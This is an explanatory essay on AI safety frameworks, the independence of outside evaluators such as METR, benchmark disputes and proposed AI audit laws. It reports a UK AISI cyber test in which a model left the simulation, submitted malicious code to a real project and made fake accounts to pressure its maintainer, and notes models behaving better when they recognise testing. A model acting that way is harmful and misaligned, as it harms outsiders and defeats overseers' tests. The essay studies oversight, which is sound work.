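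On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

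Both decisions were costly, but OpenAI's is more persuasive because it involved a finished product with a launch date. Anthropic's training delay is harder to assess from outside. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a pretence, but neither reader had any way to check.

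The two cases are weaker evidence about safety frameworks than they first appear. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, but not for a tendency to deceive. Anthropic acted on a standard it had recently decided to require, though its policy allowed it to continue. In both cases the people in charge used their discretion to be careful. That reflects well on them, but people with the same discretion could decide differently next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, had made this point about earlier slowdowns at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

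Astra's Critical rating is better evidence that a written threshold can constrain the company that wrote it. OpenAI had defined the level in advance, concluded that its own model had reached it, and required stronger safeguards as a result.

### Why the stops can't be turned into a rate

Suppose one company develops two models that a well-informed outsider would have held back, and it holds back both. A second company develops twenty such models and also holds back two. Both can truthfully announce that they held back two models, but the first company's limits worked every time and the second's worked one time in ten. Outsiders would need to know about the eighteen models the second company didn't hold back to tell the two companies apart.

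Those eighteen are hard to find because each release followed the rules. Somebody had concluded that the model was below the threshold, that a test had overstated the danger, or that the safeguards were adequate, so the decision didn't look like ignoring a limit. A company also has more reason to publicise a stop, which makes it look responsible, than a close call that ended in a release.

Outsiders spotted the mismatch in the GPT-5.3-Codex case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's classification. If OpenAI had rated the model just below High, they would have seen no mismatch. If a company gives them access, outsiders can examine some of these judgments, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

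A company could make its record easier to assess by publishing every threshold decision in the same form, including decisions that cleared a model. Each entry would give the wording of the threshold when testing began, the result, any remaining doubts and any dissent. Readers could then use later evidence to check how often the company had been wrong, and in which direction. OpenAI's two statements on Astra come close to this for one model.

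### Separating roles inside a company

A company can separate some roles without giving up control. It can have a safety board review the decisions of the people who build and sell the models, and have safety staff report to someone whose success doesn't depend on a model's launch. It can also commit to its thresholds before seeing any results.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles a safety board and recommends safeguards, but OpenAI describes it as an internal group of company leaders. The group can include people from outside the team that built a model, but they work for the same company and probably hold the same kind of shares, so they don't have a different incentive.

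Anthropic's trust is more independent, and its powers have grown. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewer needs its approval. But for an ordinary release, it receives the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. When the policy itself changes, the board must consult the trust but doesn't need its consent.

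Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives reports that someone has broken it. These duties are difficult to combine, so Anthropic also lets staff complain to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, anonymously if they wish. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a summary every three months. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the number of complaints, so outsiders can't tell from the policy whether staff use this second route. An outside firm checks each year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

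The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns is the clearest sign that internal objections can succeed. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making such decisions earlier, by requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. At that stage there is no launch date to miss, so an objection is less disruptive and there should be less pressure to overrule it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

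The easiest way to separate the two roles is to fix thresholds before the results come in, because this needs no new people. The company then commits to a limit before it knows which judgment it would prefer. The usual objection is that the science changes too fast for fixed thresholds, and Anthropic's experience with outdated tests supports it. As a compromise, the company could change its rules at any time but apply a looser rule only to models whose testing has not yet begun.

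The compromise would have made a difference in May 2025. On May 14, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who might manage a theft hardly changed the risk. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Under the compromise, Anthropic could still have changed the standard, but Opus 4 would have had to meet the old one.

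## Are outside evaluators independent of the companies they test?

An outside evaluator is a body other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. It is not necessarily independent, because the developer may still choose it, decide what it sees and for how long, and block its report. When plants in Gujarat hired and paid their own outside pollution auditors, the auditors passed plants that were over the limit.

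It is easier to judge an evaluator's independence one part at a time.

- Selection: who picks the evaluator, and who can replace it.
- Payment: who funds the work, in cash or in kind.
- Access and time: who decides which models, records and people the evaluator can reach, and when.
- Standard: who decides what counts as safe enough.
- Publication: who can delay, cut or block the findings.
- Staff: where the evaluators used to work, where they may work next, and whom they know.

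Most of these factors matter because they can give an evaluator a reason to favour the company. Access matters instead because even a fair and skilful evaluator will reach the wrong verdict if the company leaves out decisive evidence. Staff background can lead to both favouritism and shared mistakes.

### What METR saw, and why it agreed

The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of the August report. Misalignment means goals or behaviour in a model that its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, ran no tests of their own for the review, and described it as relatively lightweight.

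Anthropic had based its case on the claims that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed) and that undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely. It had also relied on the claim that if a model did try something catastrophic, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it in most cases.

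METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk was low as of July 2026. But Jurkovic and colleagues believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

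The reason for agreeing matters because capabilities change quickly. To use invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful goals, get past the safeguards and be able to carry out its plan, and that the chances of these are 10 percent, 20 percent and 0.1 percent. Multiplied together, they give 0.002 percent. If the next model is far more capable and the last figure rises to 50 percent, the total becomes 1 percent, 500 times higher, even though the model's goals and the safeguards are no worse. A company that reads METR's verdict as approval of its safeguards would be unprepared for that increase.

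The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have reached that conclusion from it, and they still can't check it, because METR described how its view changed without showing them the examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review and to redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR says that Anthropic's comments led only to small changes that didn't affect METR's conclusions. Anthropic's decision to let such a critical review appear is evidence of good faith, but it is a weak basis for trusting reviews in general, because the public doesn't learn about the reviews that companies veto. If an evaluator wrote ten reviews, four of them critical, and the company blocked three of the critical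 ones, the public would see seven reviews, only one of them critical.

### What changed with more access

METR's other work on Anthropic shows how much an outside review depends on what the company provides. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating research. Anthropic planned changes to the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what the company's response had changed.

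In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to provide one, solving some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and partly on what it called "a small amount" of further evidence from Anthropic. METR would have needed less of Anthropic's help with harder tasks ready. This is a problem for any safety argument that relies on limited capability, including the one METR found most convincing in October.

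METR had much more information for its most recent review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic supplied the private report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but it thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings. The October and November reviews covered different risks, so METR's greater doubt can't be attributed to the extra access alone.

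Anthropic had meanwhile changed the terms for future work. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic also gave up its veto. Sizov (2026, in Ukrainian) quotes the new rules in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood with Employee-Level Access*. Anthropic may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. A company trying to hide an embarrassing result would now have to fit it into one of these categories and risk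 METR objecting in public.

Outside access can expose problems before the outsider has read anything. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude got into other people's systems during security tests, and it reported three. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, that search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while they were assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and it found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside reader had made the company check whether its own list was complete. (The wider search still relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct.)

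### When the evaluator is part of the incident

All four of those incidents happened in tests built by one of Anthropic's outside partners. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An outside evaluator can cause an accident as well as report one, and an evaluator that has caused one has its own conduct to defend, as a company would.

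The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a security challenge in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. On July 28, 2026, it discovered that some models had gone beyond the simulation and targeted real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

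The institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that the institute counted 19 such actions across 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the developer rejected the malicious code, and the institute found no harm to anyone.

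The institute would look better if people blamed the model for the event, and Anthropic would look better if they blamed the test. Neither explanation is enough alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent) and in one of the other 79 runs, so the test can't be the only cause. But no model could have reached a stranger's software project without a live connection.

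Both organisations investigated and published their findings together in October. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute announced real-time monitoring and tighter network controls for future tests, and scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for incidents it might have missed.

The institute also tested whether the model had attacked because it thought everything was part of the game. When the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This experiment is more useful than either party's opinion because another laboratory could repeat it. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so their better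 behaviour may not carry over to real use.

Anthropic had been less frank about other incidents in which Claude attacked outsiders' systems. In a letter to Congress, the company described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms that includes this letter. The company later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

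A third body with no part in the test or the model would be better suited to investigate an incident like the institute's. METR set a precedent the same summer when it examined an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

### How access can distort an outside score

Two disputes from 2025 show how a company can influence a benchmark score, which looks more objective than a risk review because an outsider sets the questions and counts the right answers.

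FrontierMath is a collection of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with no more than 2 percent for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

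Epoch AI replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and admitted it should have pushed harder for openness. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken this promise. But a verbal promise is hard to check, and a company can gain from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that does best on similar questions.

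The public version of o3 solved about 10 percent of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The difference from OpenAI's December result is not strong evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, had probably used more computing power, and had used a different set of problems. Still, for four months the only public score came from OpenAI, which had made the model and paid for the test.

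Epoch AI later responded by holding back about 50 solutions from OpenAI and publishing the terms of access. If a model does much better on the problems its maker has seen than on the others, something is wrong. But with so few hidden problems, the comparison can detect only large effects. If the visible set has about 240 problems and a model is expected to solve a quarter of the problems in each set, a gap of up to 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

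The second dispute concerned Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

This inflates a score even when the votes are honest. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves a measured rating by 10 points either way. The best of the 27 will come out about 20 points too high on average. A developer that submits one version gets no such advantage. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, and this data can help a developer tune its models to the voters' taste.

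The Arena's operators disputed some of the figures and argued that nobody was treated unfairly, since any developer was free to submit more versions. But that freedom is of little use to a small laboratory with one model. More votes after release would gradually correct a lucky start, but only if the public version receives them. In Meta's case, an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation received the votes and reached second place, while the version that people could download ranked far lower. The operators then tightened their rules. The critics also had a stake, since several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, but their counts can still be checked.

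### Proposals and laws

Anthropic chose METR as an outside evaluator. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Several proposals would give companies less control over who evaluates them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, including how they use models internally, protect them from theft and make safety decisions. The paper grades audits by four levels of assurance.

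- Level 1 is the best of current practice. They recommend it as the minimum for all leading-edge AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. They want the most advanced companies to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A review that relies entirely on the company's own report, as METR's did in October, leaves most of the company's statements unchecked. A team with its own access to internal tools is better placed to reach level 2, but even its "safe" verdict would depend on the company not hiding something important.

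To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't choose a lenient one, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards, which would stop the industry from writing them alone. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work if companies adopted the proposal. That is a reason to read it carefully, though few people outside such organisations have done this kind of evaluation.

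A bipartisan bill in the United States, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make some of this law. An official in the Commerce Department would license and supervise independent verification organisations. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate if the company follows it. An auditor would then certify whether the company does follow it.

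The first question fills a gap in California's SB 53. The company would still write the framework, but someone else could judge it too weak. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, says the threshold for very large developers is $5 billion in revenue. It also says that verifiers would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules and that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, gives the general civil penalty as up to $1 million per violation per day.

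Licensing verifiers leaves open who picks and pays them. If developers do both, verifiers will have the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had before the reforms.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by the end of the current term in early January 2027. Anthropic has also drafted its own bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that is stronger in some ways, weaker in others, and would override a good deal of state law. A company that proposes the rules for its own evaluators is again trying to set the standards, even if legislators have the final say.

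The European Union already has powers of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

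| | METR's team at Anthropic | FRONTIER Act (a bill) | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | Government licenses the verifiers | The Commission, which may do the work itself |
| Who controls access | Anthropic grants it | The law would require verification | The Commission can demand it |
| Who sets the standard | METR uses its own judgment | The company writes a framework, and a verifier judges whether it is adequate | The AI Act, as the Commission applies it |
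| Who can publish | METR, with redactions in set categories | Developers publish their own reports, with redactions | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Who can act on a bad verdict | Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary, if the danger is catastrophic and imminent | The Commission |

The Commission ranks as the most independent of the three, but its verdicts will not necessarily be the most accurate. Its officials have to know what to ask for, whereas a team inside the company may hear about a problem informally from colleagues.

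### Expertise, secrecy and personal ties

There may not be enough qualified evaluators. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has about 35 employees, probably only a small fraction of whom evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands. A team that small can't follow everything the company does. It doesn't have to if it can choose what to examine and the company can't predict its choice, but its members need to know the company well enough to recognise the records that matter.

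Lawmakers have noticed the shortage. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, monitor whether there are enough verifiers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models, but excuses them if they search and can't find a qualified one. That exception is realistic, though it would be dangerous if it became routine. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialist groups share the work of an audit. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses repeatable tests as well as access and expertise, as EconoTimes reports. Other people can rerun such a test without being as skilled as the team that designed it. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

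Companies also have legitimate secrets, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers and details of its training could help competitors. Industry critics objected to an earlier draft of the American bill partly because of its data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brundage and colleagues answer that financial auditors and potential buyers of a company already handle such information under strict agreements. The most sensitive material could go to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises. The full report could go to the board and sometimes to a regulator, and a redacted version to the public.

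This makes it safer for a company to open its files, but the public still has to trust the auditor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks that isn't good enough. In her view, the science of AI risk is too immature to "verify" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. She says evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and tell a tough evaluator from a lenient one.

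METR has partly done this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states whether the companies removed anything important to its conclusions. Its account of the attack on Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts it used. The public also didn't get to see the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, which are the kind of evidence Cotra wants people to see.

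The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators may not be independent of the companies they test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. It has also received $10 million through a programme at the research organisation RAND. RAND got the money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but concedes that this can't be proved.

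METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate at a time when Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which counts against the idea that METR simply protects its friends. The ties could still have less visible effects, such as on which questions the staff think to ask or how they settle close calls. Gyges is also right that METR has no authority. Anthropic can end the arrangement, so METR may hesitate to report its most damaging findings. The October terms protect what METR may publish, but guaranteeing the length of the arrangement, and requiring public reasons for ending it early, would protect METR better.

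Stricter rules on money and friendships would reduce favouritism, but they wouldn't help with assumptions that METR and Anthropic staff share because they trained in the same small field and read the same work. If both groups overestimate how hard it is for a model to act unnoticed, an evaluator with no ties to the company could make the same mistake. The best protection is probably Cotra's proposal to let scientists from other fields examine the evidence, because they have less to gain from faster progress in AI and haven't already agreed on what to worry about.
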